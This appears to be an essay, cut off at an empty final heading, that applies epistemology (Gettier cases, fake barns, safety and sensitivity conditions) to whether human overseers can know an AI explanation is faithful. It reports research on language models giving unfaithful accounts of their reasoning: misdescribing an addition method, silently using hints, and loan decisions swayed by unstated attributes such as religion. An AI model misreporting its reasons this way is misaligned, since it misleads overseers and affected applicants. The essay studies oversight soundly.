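# Can Human Overseers Know That an AI's Explanation Is Accurate When Many Such Explanations Are Not?

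## The overseer, the explanation and what there is to know

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, judges an AI system's output and can accept or overrule it. For example, the overseer might be a loan officer who reviews loan applications that a model has refused, or a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis before treating the patient.

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output) and interpret the system's output correctly. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the main compliance date for standalone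 high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the oversight requirements unchanged.

Overseers seldom see how a system reached its output. A modern language model produces each word through billions of arithmetic operations, and nobody can simply read a reason off them. Instead, the overseer gets an AI explanation, which is a statement or display, from the system or from a tool applied to it, of why the system produced the output. Some of these explanations are accurate, but many that look just like them are not. Suppose an overseer reads an accurate one and believes it. She then has a true belief about the system, but it is harder to say whether she has knowledge. Philosophers were debating similar cases, involving clocks and barns, long before language models existed.

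### Where explanations come from

The kind of explanation most people meet first is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out 13 from Pythagoras's theorem, adds the lengths and answers 30. Writing the steps often improves the answer, because the model can build on them. The text also looks like a record of how the model got there, but a better answer doesn't show that the record is accurate.

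A model can also explain an answer it has already given. Barez and colleagues describe research by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Some of that activity worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly this size ("something near 36" plus something near 60), while other activity did addition. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as taught in school, and did not mention the lookup table.

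Other explanations come from a separate program run on the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes the common formats. A feature-importance method such as SHAP scores how much each input, for instance income or job tenure, contributed to the output. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image or text that most influenced the output. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income above $3,000. These tools have their own problems. For example, running the approximate version of SHAP twice with different random seeds may produce two different sets of important inputs for the same decision.

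A display of this kind is a claim about the model and can be false, even though it can look like a measurement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make this point about heat-maps, which colour the words of a text by their supposed importance. A researcher can test a heat-map by deleting the words marked as most important and seeing whether the model's decision changes.

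### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg also gave the field its standard way of stating the problem. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. Both terms were already in use, but many researchers confused them, or tested for one and wrote as if they had tested for the other.

The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and takes it to show how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge, because an odd-looking one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

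They also invent a system that shows how useful an explanation can be without being faithful. It produces heat-maps over text, highlighting random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these maps than without them, because highlighted punctuation is a good sign that the answer is wrong. Yet every map misrepresents what the model relied on. The system would have scored well in an experiment that measured only the users' success.

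Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right for an overseer who has only the text, since she can judge little beyond how convincing it is. But she may be able to find out whether it is faithful if she has other evidence, such as a record of how the model behaves when somebody changes its inputs.

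Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful report. First, the stated steps must affect the answer, so a step that the model could have negated without changing the answer does not count. Second, the answer must depend on those steps and not on something else. In their triangle example, if the question includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint. Third, the report must be complete, which means including every factor that mattered causally, though not every operation. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound, but Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about this requirement. They say that it is not strict, since a model can reason badly, and then count all four as jointly necessary. The first statement is better for oversight, because a model that refuses a loan for a bad reason and reports that reason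 has given a faithful and very useful explanation.

Few explanations will meet such a standard perfectly, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree. They suggest, among other things, assessing it for a small set of similar inputs, or even a single input, so that people could rely on a particular explanation even if the method behind it often fails. The overseer is in a similar position, since she has to judge one explanation from a source with a mixed record.

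### Three questions about one decision

Martens and colleagues observe that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and that even data scientists with experience of causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. An overseer has three separate questions to ask about any output: whether the answer is right, whether the explanation is faithful, and whether the explanation tells her how the world works.

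A model can easily give a correct answer with an inaccurate explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. It therefore reaches the right perimeter through steps it did not write down. A model can also give a wrong answer and accurately report how it got there.

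Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate explanation of a model does not reveal anything about the thing the model predicts, however good the model and the explanation become. They write f for the process in the world, h\* for the model that approximates it, and g\* = E(h\*) for the explanation that a method E extracts from the model. Reliability compares the outputs of h\* with the outcomes of f, and faithfulness compares g\* with h\*. Neither comparison uses the inner structure of f, so the two together cannot show that the model works as the world does.

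Their first case is a real study, published in 2021 by DeGrave and colleagues, of neural networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the image edges and on laterality markers, the small letters that mark left and right. The maps were faithful on this point, since swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers had nothing to do with disease and predicted the label only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

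Wider testing caught that fault, but Oh and Jin then describe one that it could not catch. Suppose one network bases its predictions on how patients are positioned, another bases them on the disease itself, and sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every population that anyone can test. The two networks make identical predictions on all the available data, so testing on that data cannot distinguish them. Only a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, and by assumption no such patient turns up. Someone would have to create such a case deliberately or look for a ward where the pattern does not hold, and both require prior knowledge of the disease.

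Oh and Jin then consider a case with no misleading feature. Two models are perfectly reliable, giving the correct output for every possible input, but only the first does so through a structure like the world's own. Both models have perfectly faithful explanations, but only the first model's explanation describes the world correctly. A scientist who happens to have the first model believes something true about the world, but her evidence would have been just as good with the second. Oh and Jin call this luck and deny that she has knowledge.

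The argument is convincing for claims about mechanism, and Oh and Jin apply it only to those. They accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions. The argument also doesn't make faithful explanations less valuable as reports about models, since a faithful map exposed the X-ray networks' shortcut. The second of the three questions is whether an overseer can know that an AI's explanation is accurate, and she can know that without knowing the answer to the third.

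### Why a true belief may not be knowledge

Oh and Jin's last step relies on the old idea that a lucky guess is not knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the analysis that most discussions start from, in which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a card player named Dylan decides that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts, only because he likes jacks. The card is the jack of hearts, but Dylan does not know that, because liking jacks does not justify his belief.

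In an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a woman checks the time on a stopped clock at the one moment in the afternoon when its hands are correct. Her belief about the time is true, but she does not know the time. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, notes that Russell used the clock only against the view that true belief is enough for knowledge, and did not try to show that the belief was justified. We can add a justification by supposing that the clock has just come back from a repairer who assured her that it was in perfect working order. She then has good grounds for trusting it, but her true belief still falls short of knowledge.

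*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one example, Smith has applied for a job. The company's president has told him that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true and he reasoned well, but it is true because of facts unrelated to his evidence.

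Requiring evidence that guarantees the truth might block such cases, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people would then know almost nothing about the world, because ordinary evidence never gives that guarantee. Most philosophers therefore allow that a justified belief can be false. But if good evidence can lead someone to a false belief, it can also lead her to one that is true for some unrelated reason, as happens with the clock. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge, though they have not agreed on what to add.

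### Ana and the refused loan

In a hypothetical case, Ana reviews loan refusals by a language model. In one refusal, the model wrote that it turned the applicant down because their debts were too high relative to their income. This is true. The model would have approved the loan if the debts had been lower, and would still have refused it if the postcode had been different. In most similar refusals, however, the postcode influenced the decision, but the model wrote the same kind of text about debt and income. Those applicants also had substantial debts, so Ana can't tell from the wording which explanations are accurate.

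Ana believes the explanation in front of her. How well placed she is to believe it depends on the version of the story:

- In version A, Ana does not know about the other refusals. The model's decisions have always looked sensible to her, and the debt figures match the file.
- In version B, she has read an audit which reports that the postcode moved most refusals of this kind, whatever the text gave as the reason.
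- In version C, she has read the audit and can also rerun the application with the postcode changed, to see whether the refusal stands.

The model, the applicant and the explanation are the same throughout. Only Ana's evidence changes.

Ana's case has a milder real counterpart. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but neither response cited religion. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one response and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Over 2,500 applications, this attribute shifted the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. This supports the part of Ana's case in which a respectable financial reason stands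 in for an unmentioned one, but not the example's assumption that the postcode moved *most* of the refusals.

A postcode is a realistic choice for the hidden factor. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) reports that adding a neighbourhood's name changes language models' ratings of its safety. The changes follow recorded violent crime, but the name also lowers the rating more where a larger share of residents is Black. A lender's model that responds to place may therefore be responding to race, even if its written reasons mention only money.

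Ana can check the debt figures against the file, which helps her decide whether the refusal was right. But she learns very little from this about whether debt was the model's reason, because the figures would also have been correct in the refusals that the postcode caused.

In version A, Ana has a true and apparently justified belief. If the model wrote about debt no matter what caused its decision, she would be like the woman with the stopped clock, which shows the same hour all day and is sometimes right. But in Ana's file, the debt ratio produced both the refusal and the sentence reporting it. Nothing failed in this case, and whatever is wrong lies in the other files, much as it does for a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of painted fronts. The stopped clock alone therefore cannot settle whether she knows.

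## Fake barns and the argument against the overseer's knowledge

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, gives an example that he later credited to the philosopher Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and naming the things they pass, including a barn. The barn is real and in full view, and Henry has excellent eyesight and enough time to look. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. Goldman then adds that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road but have no back walls or interiors. Henry has just arrived and has not come across one yet, but if a façade had stood on that spot, he would have taken it for a barn. Goldman thinks that once we learn this, we are strongly inclined to take back the claim that he knows.

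Henry has the same true belief and the same evidence in both versions, so the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief gives the same answer both times. Goldman had earlier proposed that a person knows a fact only if her belief is causally connected to it. He admits that this proposal doesn't distinguish the two versions either, because the barn causes Henry's belief in both.

### Relevant alternatives

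Goldman's solution starts from an old sense of "know" that means "tell apart", as in knowing a hawk from a handsaw. A person knows something only if she can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant possible situation in which her belief would be false (a "relevant alternative"). Suppose Sam sees Judy and correctly takes her to be Judy, but her identical twin, Trudy, might well have been there instead. If Sam would have taken Trudy for Judy, he does not know that he is looking at Judy. If he regularly gets the twins right, he can know, even if he has no idea how he does it. By the same standard, Ana would only have to respond differently to faithful and unfaithful explanations, without having to explain how she recognises the unfaithful ones.

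The word "relevant" is important because nobody can rule out every alternative. Nobody can rule out that they are dreaming or, in an example of Russell's, that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Goldman therefore distinguishes possible alternatives from relevant ones. Even in a district without façades, it is possible that the object by the road is a façade. Having façades nearby makes that possibility relevant.

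Goldman asks how near the façades have to be for the possibility that Henry is looking at one to be relevant. Would it be relevant if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone? He describes two views. On the first, Henry's circumstances determine which alternatives are relevant, so there is a correct answer even if it is hard to find. On the second, the circumstances do not settle the matter, and the answer depends partly on whoever is talking about Henry. Speakers tend to take an alternative seriously when it is likely, when it resembles the actual situation, or when something, such as a class on Descartes, has made them think of it. Goldman is attracted to the second view but officially stays neutral.

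The choice between these views matters for Ana in version A, where she has not heard about the other refusals. On the first view, those refusals either are or are not relevant to her, and that determines whether she can know her explanation is accurate. On the second, an auditor who has just discovered the postcode effect could say that Ana doesn't know, her manager, who has never heard of it, could say that she does, and both could be right. The second view may describe well how people use the word "know", but it would not help a bank decide whether Ana's reviews are good enough.

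Blake-Turner (2020), in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment*, applies the same idea to journalism. Fake stories can threaten a reader's knowledge of true ones, because they make alternatives salient and therefore relevant. If so, publicity about unfaithful AI explanations could deprive overseers of knowledge even when the explanations in front of them are accurate.

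### Luck in the surroundings

Henry is lucky, but in a different way from the people in most of the older examples. In a typical case of the older kind, from *Knowledge and Luck*, Katie leaves her blue pen on the coffee table and goes to take a shower. While she is away, two burglars come in. One steals the pen, and the other absent-mindedly leaves his own identical pen in its place. If Katie still believes that there is a blue pen on the table, she is right, but the pen she saw is not what makes her belief true. Philosophers call this intervening luck, because something comes between the person's ability and the truth, and a second accident then makes her belief true anyway.

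Henry believes there is a barn because he sees one, and nothing comes between the barn and his belief. His luck is environmental because it lies in his surroundings. *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding* describes this kind of case as one where a person forms her belief in a way that normally gives knowledge, but the belief's truth depends a good deal on an environment in which she could easily have formed a false one.

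Ana's luck is environmental too, which makes her problem hard to detect. Someone who traced her refusal from beginning to end would find nothing wrong, whereas investigating Katie's table would reveal the theft.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all epistemologists agreed until the twenty-first century that any such luck rules out knowledge. They now disagree about some cases, including Henry's.

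### An unstable verdict

Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, reports that the most common answer among philosophers is that the driver does not know, and lists Goldman, Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and John Greco on that side. William Lycan, Stephen Hetherington, Ernest Sosa and John Turri are among those who say that he does know, because his eyes are working properly and he believes what they show him. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, raise the more radical possibility that the concept of knowledge never led to a stable negative verdict on the case until certain philosophical traditions had shaped it.

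Judgments about whether Henry knows are unstable when the story changes a little. Goldman's façades seem harmless when they are in Sweden. If they are moved to the next county, then the next village, then the far side of the road, most people who deny that the original Henry knows will at some point deny it here too, but it's hard to see what could make one particular mile decisive. The number of façades raises the same difficulty. It seems excessive to say that Henry doesn't know a barn when he sees one if the district contains a thousand barns and one façade, but many people hesitate to say that he does if it contains a thousand façades and one barn. There is no obvious place to draw the line between these cases.

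Paulson describes another variation, which keeps the same county but specifies the driver's location more precisely. The county is full of façades, but she is at the one spot where things are as they look. Her eyesight is a poor guide to barns across the county but a perfectly good one at that spot, where hearing about the façades would mislead her. Similarly, Ana's file belongs both to a group of refusals with mostly unfaithful explanations and to the much smaller group in which debt really was the reason.

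Paulson thinks this line of thought explains why people want to say that the driver knows, but does not accept it as a full defence. The driver is assuming that conditions are normal, which they are not. She isn't assuming that she has stopped at the one spot with a real barn, and she would have no right to. As a compromise, Paulson proposes that she has "coach-class" knowledge, a lesser grade than first-class, because her reasons are good in themselves but rest on a background assumption that the façades undermine. Whatever one thinks of the grades, the diagnosis fits Ana well. Her evidence about this file is fine, but she assumes, probably without ever having thought about it, that text of this kind is normally an accurate account of the model's reasons.

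García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, suggests that the two camps are thinking of different abilities. Henry can tell barns from cows, tractors and silos, but he lacks the broader ability to tell them from façades as well. Both are abilities to recognise barns, and people rarely say which one they mean. Similarly, an art student who has studied Velázquez alongside Goya and Murillo may pick out a Velázquez from their paintings every time, though this would be little use against a good forger. Ana can tell some bad explanations from good ones. She would notice if the text gave the wrong debt figures or praised an applicant whom the model had refused, but she can't tell a refusal caused by debt from one caused by the postcode.

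### What people outside philosophy say

Since philosophers disagree, some researchers have asked other people. *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 234 volunteers in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks. The study's story uses houses instead of barns. A tornado has destroyed most of the buildings in a rural area, and the townspeople have put up house façades to keep tourists coming. A man named Gerald drives through with his young son and points out a cow and a house, both real.

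Each volunteer read one of two versions, in which Gerald had passed either no façades yet or many. In half of the conditions, volunteers then answered whether Gerald knew that he saw a house. In the others, they answered the same question about the cow, which served as a control because there were no fake cows. Answers ran from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). Colaço and colleagues excluded everyone who did not say both that Gerald saw the house or cow and that he thought he saw it, which left 169 people.

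| Version of the story | Mean rating, cow | Mean rating, house |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has passed no façades yet | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has already passed many façades | 5.19 | 4.51 |

People were somewhat less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, but their average answer was still well on the "knows" side of the midpoint. Whether he had already passed any façades made no detectable difference. This is a little surprising, since a Gerald who has driven past many of them has presumably been fooled many times. People also disagreed a lot about the house, with ratings much more spread out than those for the cow.

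Some of that disagreement was associated with age. Participants aged 30 or under gave the house an average of 4.89, almost the same as they gave the cow. Those over 30 gave the house 3.64 and the cow 5.34. Taken alone, this would suggest that people come to share the philosophers' verdict through experience, perhaps through having been wrong.

However, later researchers could not replicate the age effect. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, list three earlier failed attempts and add their own. They gave the version with many façades to people online, excluded anyone who had a philosophy degree or had heard of Gettier cases, and analysed a sample of 395. Of these, 65.8% said that Gerald knew. Age and education made no difference, but women were more likely than men to say that he knew (72.2% against 59.8%).

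Bergenholtz and colleagues also tested Sosa's suggestion that readers disagree because they fill in the details of a story differently. They showed some participants a picture of the scene along with the text. More people then understood that the house was real, but the share who said that Gerald knew hardly changed. Willingness to take risks did not predict the answers, but a leaning towards epistemic subjectivism did, which is roughly the view that whether someone knows depends on how things are from that person's point of view.

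These surveys don't show that Gerald knows. Two thirds of people may be using "know" loosely, or judging how sensible he is rather than how well placed he is to know. But the surveys make it risky to argue that Ana lacks knowledge simply because Henry obviously lacks it too. The argument needs a reason that would still hold for someone who doesn't share the intuition. A natural candidate is that Henry would have been wrong in most other places along that road, which neither camp disputes.

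### Digital fake barns

In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) applies Henry's case to deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos of things that never happened. One example resembles an overseer's work. Derek, a radiologist, is examining a batch of scans for lung cancer. A hacker has added fake tumours to every scan except the one Derek happens to open. He studies it carefully and concludes, correctly, that it shows no tumour. His eyesight and training are good, but Matthews thinks it would be a mistake to say that he knows this, because he could so easily have opened one of the altered scans.

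The example comes from a real experiment that Mirsky and colleagues published in 2019. Matthews reports that radiologists failed to spot the fake tumours 90% of the time. Even after the researchers told them about the fakes, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the altered scans. So they could not reliably tell altered scans from real ones, and a warning only partly helped.

Matthews hopes that people will be less inclined to grant knowledge in realistic cases like this one, because such cases leave less for the reader to fill in. That is possible, but Matthews offers no survey of the new cases, and the picture in the experiment by Bergenholtz and colleagues supplied many details without changing the verdict.

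Now suppose that the hacker altered only one scan and Derek opened a different one. Matthews uses this version against Pritchard, who holds that a person lacks knowledge if, in a situation very similar to the actual one, the same basis would have led her to a false belief. Pritchard measures similarity by how much would have to be different, not by probability. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but very little would have to change for it to win. By that measure, Derek could still too easily have been wrong to have knowledge, and so could anyone who watches a genuine video online while a few excellent fakes are in circulation. Matthews concludes that Pritchard's view leads to local scepticism, in which people would know very little from online video even if nearly everything they believed from it was true.

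Matthews treats this as an objection to Pritchard's view and does not endorse the scepticism. People learn too much from video for a theory to dismiss it as a source of knowledge. But one step in the argument is weak. Matthews thinks Pritchard could still say that Henry has knowledge in a district with a single façade, because our own world is much more like Derek's than Henry's. Whether each man has knowledge should instead depend on how close he is to a mistake in his own world. One façade among twenty barns puts Henry as close to a mistake as one altered scan among twenty puts Derek, so a single fake should undermine both men's knowledge or neither's.

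The same scepticism would follow for overseers if one unfaithful explanation in a thousand were enough to destroy knowledge of all the others. No overseer would know that any AI explanation was accurate, and it would be pointless to ask which overseers are badly placed. Ana's case does not depend on such a strict standard, because *most* explanations like hers are unfaithful. It may also count against her that the same model wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful explanations, whereas Derek's fakes come from a hacker and his genuine scans from a scanner.

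### The argument about Ana

The case against Ana's knowledge in version A can now be set out in steps:

1. Ana knows that the explanation is accurate only if she could not easily have been wrong about it.
2. Unfaithful explanations are common among those she could easily have met.
3. She could not have told them apart from this one.
4. So she could easily have been wrong.
5. So she does not know that the explanation is accurate.

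Ana may have read the file thoroughly and be fully justified in her belief, and the argument would still apply. It also doesn't require anyone to find it obvious that Henry lacks knowledge, because premise 1 replaces that intuition.

Philosophers who grant Henry knowledge will mostly want to reject premise 1. In their view, Ana has a true belief, formed sensibly from an accurate report, and what happens in other files doesn't affect whether she knows, just as the façades don't affect whether Henry does. Sosa takes a middle position, on which someone like Henry has a basic kind of knowledge but lacks a higher kind, because he doesn't properly grasp whether his situation is a good one for judging barns. Applied to Ana, this would mean that she knows the explanation is accurate but isn't in a position to vouch for it, and many employers would want her to be able to do both.

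Others accept the conclusion but don't need premise 1 to reach it. Matthews explains that Greco denies that Derek has the relevant ability, since a person who can't distinguish genuine scans from fakes is not reliable where fakes are common. Littlejohn's *Fake barns and false dilemmas* (2014) also defends the idea that knowledge is success through ability, and argues that critics who want to add a separate condition against luck have misunderstood what an ability is.

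Critics dispute Premise 2 in two ways. Some say that unfaithful explanations are rarer than the argument supposes. The story about Ana stipulates that they are common, but for a real system somebody would have to find out. Others accept that they are common but dispute which explanations Ana could easily have met. Goldman and Matthews put the question about error differently. Goldman asks what Henry would have believed if a façade had stood *on that very site*, while Matthews asks what would have happened if Derek had opened *a different scan*. For Ana, the two questions may have different answers. Another file could easily have landed on her desk, and she would probably have been wrong about it. But this applicant's refusal did not depend on the postcode, and perhaps it could not easily have done so. A critic who considers only this refusal can therefore accept that most other refusals have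 unfaithful explanations and still deny that Ana could easily have been wrong.

A critic of premise 3 holds that overseers can tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones through training, experience with a particular model, or small signs in the text that they could not describe. Goldman's twins example shows that this ability would be enough for knowledge, since Sam needs no theory of how he recognises Judy. But an overseer's own confidence is poor evidence that she has the ability. Henry is also certain that he can recognise barns, and someone would have to test him with façades to find out whether he can tell them from real barns.

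## Safety: whether the overseer could easily have been wrong

According to premise 1, Ana knows that the explanation is accurate only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Philosophers call this condition safety. It is appealing partly because it gives a simple account of the stopped clock. If the woman had looked a few minutes earlier or later, she would have formed a false belief about the time in the same way, so she doesn't know the time even when she happens to be right.

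"Easily" is vague, and philosophers usually explain it with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one. A world where Ana picked up a different file this morning is close, while a world without banks is remote. A belief is safe if it is true in the close worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Philosophers disagree about what "the same way" means, but for now we can take Ana's way to be reading the explanation and comparing its figures with the file.

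### Three versions of the condition

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the versions of the condition that Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended. Sosa's 1999 version requires that if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true. He allows no false belief in that proposition in any close possible world, but he doesn't count false beliefs in other propositions.

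In Williamson's version of safety, someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He too allows no errors in close worlds, but he counts more things as errors, including a false belief in a slightly different proposition, held on a slightly different basis.

Pritchard is more lenient, requiring the belief to be true in most nearby worlds and in all of the very closest ones. This follows from his account of luck, on which a person is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses them by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre, because less would have had to change for it to hit. Pritchard states the condition for a single proposition but says it can be extended to others that the believer might have come to believe by the same method.

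These versions give different results for Ana in version A. She believes that the model refused this applicant because of debt. On Sosa's version, whether that belief is safe depends only on how firmly the debts settled this one decision, because her beliefs about the other files are different beliefs. If the applicant's debts were far above anything the model ever accepts, debt would still have been the reason in every close world, and Ana's belief is safe. If the application was borderline, the postcode might have decided the outcome in a slightly different run of the model while the text stayed the same, and her belief is unsafe. We know from the story that debt was the reason, but not by how wide a margin.

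On Williamson's version of safety, the other files do matter. Ana could easily have opened the next file, read much the same text and believed it, and she would probably have been wrong. Because that case is similar to her actual one, her belief is unsafe.

Pritchard's extended version gives the same result, and Ana fails both parts of it. Most explanations like hers are unfaithful, so she would be wrong in most nearby worlds. She would also be wrong in some of the very closest worlds, because opening a different file is a very small change.

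Williamson and Pritchard would disagree about whether Ana knows an explanation is accurate if unfaithful explanations were rare. Suppose that only one explanation in 200 is unfaithful, and that all of these come from a branch whose files reach Ana only when a colleague is ill. If a world in which the colleague is ill counts as close, one mistake there is enough for Williamson to deny that Ana knows. Pritchard could reply that this world is near but not among the nearest, and so tolerate the mistake. He could not give this reply if the same few files were scattered through Ana's own pile, which is why Matthews could reach a sceptical conclusion from a single altered scan.

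| Version | Which mistakes count | How many it allows | Ana in version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa | False beliefs about the same refusal | None in any close world | Safe if debt settled the refusal by a wide margin, otherwise unsafe |
| Williamson | Also similar false beliefs on a similar basis | None in any close world | Unsafe |
| Pritchard (extended) | Also other false beliefs from the same method | None in the closest worlds, a few in other nearby ones | Unsafe |

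### Why mistakes about other things count

The main disagreement about Ana is therefore whether her possible mistakes about other files count. There are good reasons, unrelated to AI, to think they do.

Arithmetic provides a counterexample to Sosa's version of safety. Suppose someone who cannot do the sums tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and the coin selects the multiplication, which is correct. A correct sum is correct in every possible world, so this belief could not have been false and is safe on Sosa's version. But the person does not know the answer, because the same method could just as easily have led to a different belief, which was false.

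Henry's barn raises the same problem, as John Hawthorne pointed out in 2004. Suppose Henry looks at the barn and thinks "that is a barn". His belief is about that particular building, which could not have been a papier-mâché façade, because a façade on the same spot would have been a different object. So his belief is not false in any close world, and on Sosa's version it is safe however many façades surround the barn. If Henry had instead thought "there is a barn in the field", his belief would probably have been unsafe. It would be strange if his knowledge depended on which of these thoughts he had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Williamson and Pritchard avoid the problem because they can count the false beliefs that Henry would have formed about the façades.

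Even Sosa's version of safety is a real test for Ana's belief, because her belief could have been false. An explanation's faithfulness depends on how it relates to the process behind the decision. The same sentence about debt and income could have come from a run in which the postcode decided the matter, and in many other files it did. Henry's belief "that is a barn" passes Sosa's version automatically, because a barn is a barn by its nature.

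Someone might object that a particular text could not have had a different origin, just as a particular person could not have had different parents. On this view, if the postcode had caused the refusal, the model would have produced a *different* text with the same wording. But this doesn't help Ana much. She also believes that the model refused this applicant because of debt, which could have been false of the very same applicant, and this is the belief her employer cares about.

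Sosa's version still seems too narrow, because it can count Ana's belief as safe for a reason that has nothing to do with how she formed it. The Encyclopedia describes Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads that oranges are fruits, and the second that America is a province of Australia. Her first belief is true and could hardly have been false, but drawing cards from that hat is no way to come to know it. Ana is more careful, because she checks the debt figures. But on whether debt was the model's reason, she too believes whatever is written in the file she happens to open. If the debts settled this refusal by a wide margin, her belief could not easily have been false, but that doesn't make her method any better.

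### Would she have believed it anyway?

Before safety became popular, many philosophers preferred a condition called sensitivity, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. We test for this by checking whether the person still holds the belief in the closest world where it is false, whereas for safety we check whether the belief is true in the close worlds where the person holds it.

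Henry may pass this test. In the closest world without that barn, the field is probably empty, so he would not believe that he was looking at a barn. It doesn't matter that façades elsewhere would fool him. But the result depends on why the façades are there. If the tornado in Colaço and colleagues' story had also destroyed the house that Gerald pointed out, the townspeople might well have put a façade in its place, and he would still have believed that he was looking at a house.

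Ana may pass the safety test even though an unfaithful explanation would have read just the same. The model would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been lower, so the closest world in which debt did not cause a refusal may be one with no refusal. Ana would then have had no explanation to read, and would not have believed that debt caused the refusal. That world is like Henry's empty field. An unfaithful explanation might require two changes, since the applicant would need both debts too small to decide the outcome and a postcode that the model penalises.

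However, passing the test in this way means very little. In one of Goldman's examples, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to give the right reading, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but only because of the distraction, and the thermometer is still unreliable. Ana's belief would likewise be sensitive only because there would have been no refusal for her to review.

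A fairer test includes only worlds where the model refuses the applicant and Ana reads its explanation. If the postcode had caused the refusal, the model would have written its usual text about debt, and she would have believed it. She fails this test, so the original claim is right under this restriction.

But failing the sensitivity test may not show that Ana lacks knowledge. If a much better system gave an unfaithful explanation only once in a million refusals, and Ana happened to read that one, she would still believe it. So if knowledge required sensitivity, no overseer who relied on reading alone would know that an explanation was faithful, however good the system. Sosa gives a similar example of a man who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute. The man seems to know that the bag will soon be in the basement, although he would have believed this even if it had snagged on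 the way down.

Nozick's condition has another well-known problem. If Ana were a handless brain in a vat, fed false experiences, she would still believe that she wasn't one, so that belief is not sensitive. Nozick had to accept that people can know they have hands without knowing that they are not handless brains in vats. Safety avoids this result because worlds in which people are such brains are remote. It also has the practical advantage that an overseer can use it to distinguish a good system from a bad one. Safety is therefore the better choice for premise 1.

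### Knowledge after a narrow escape

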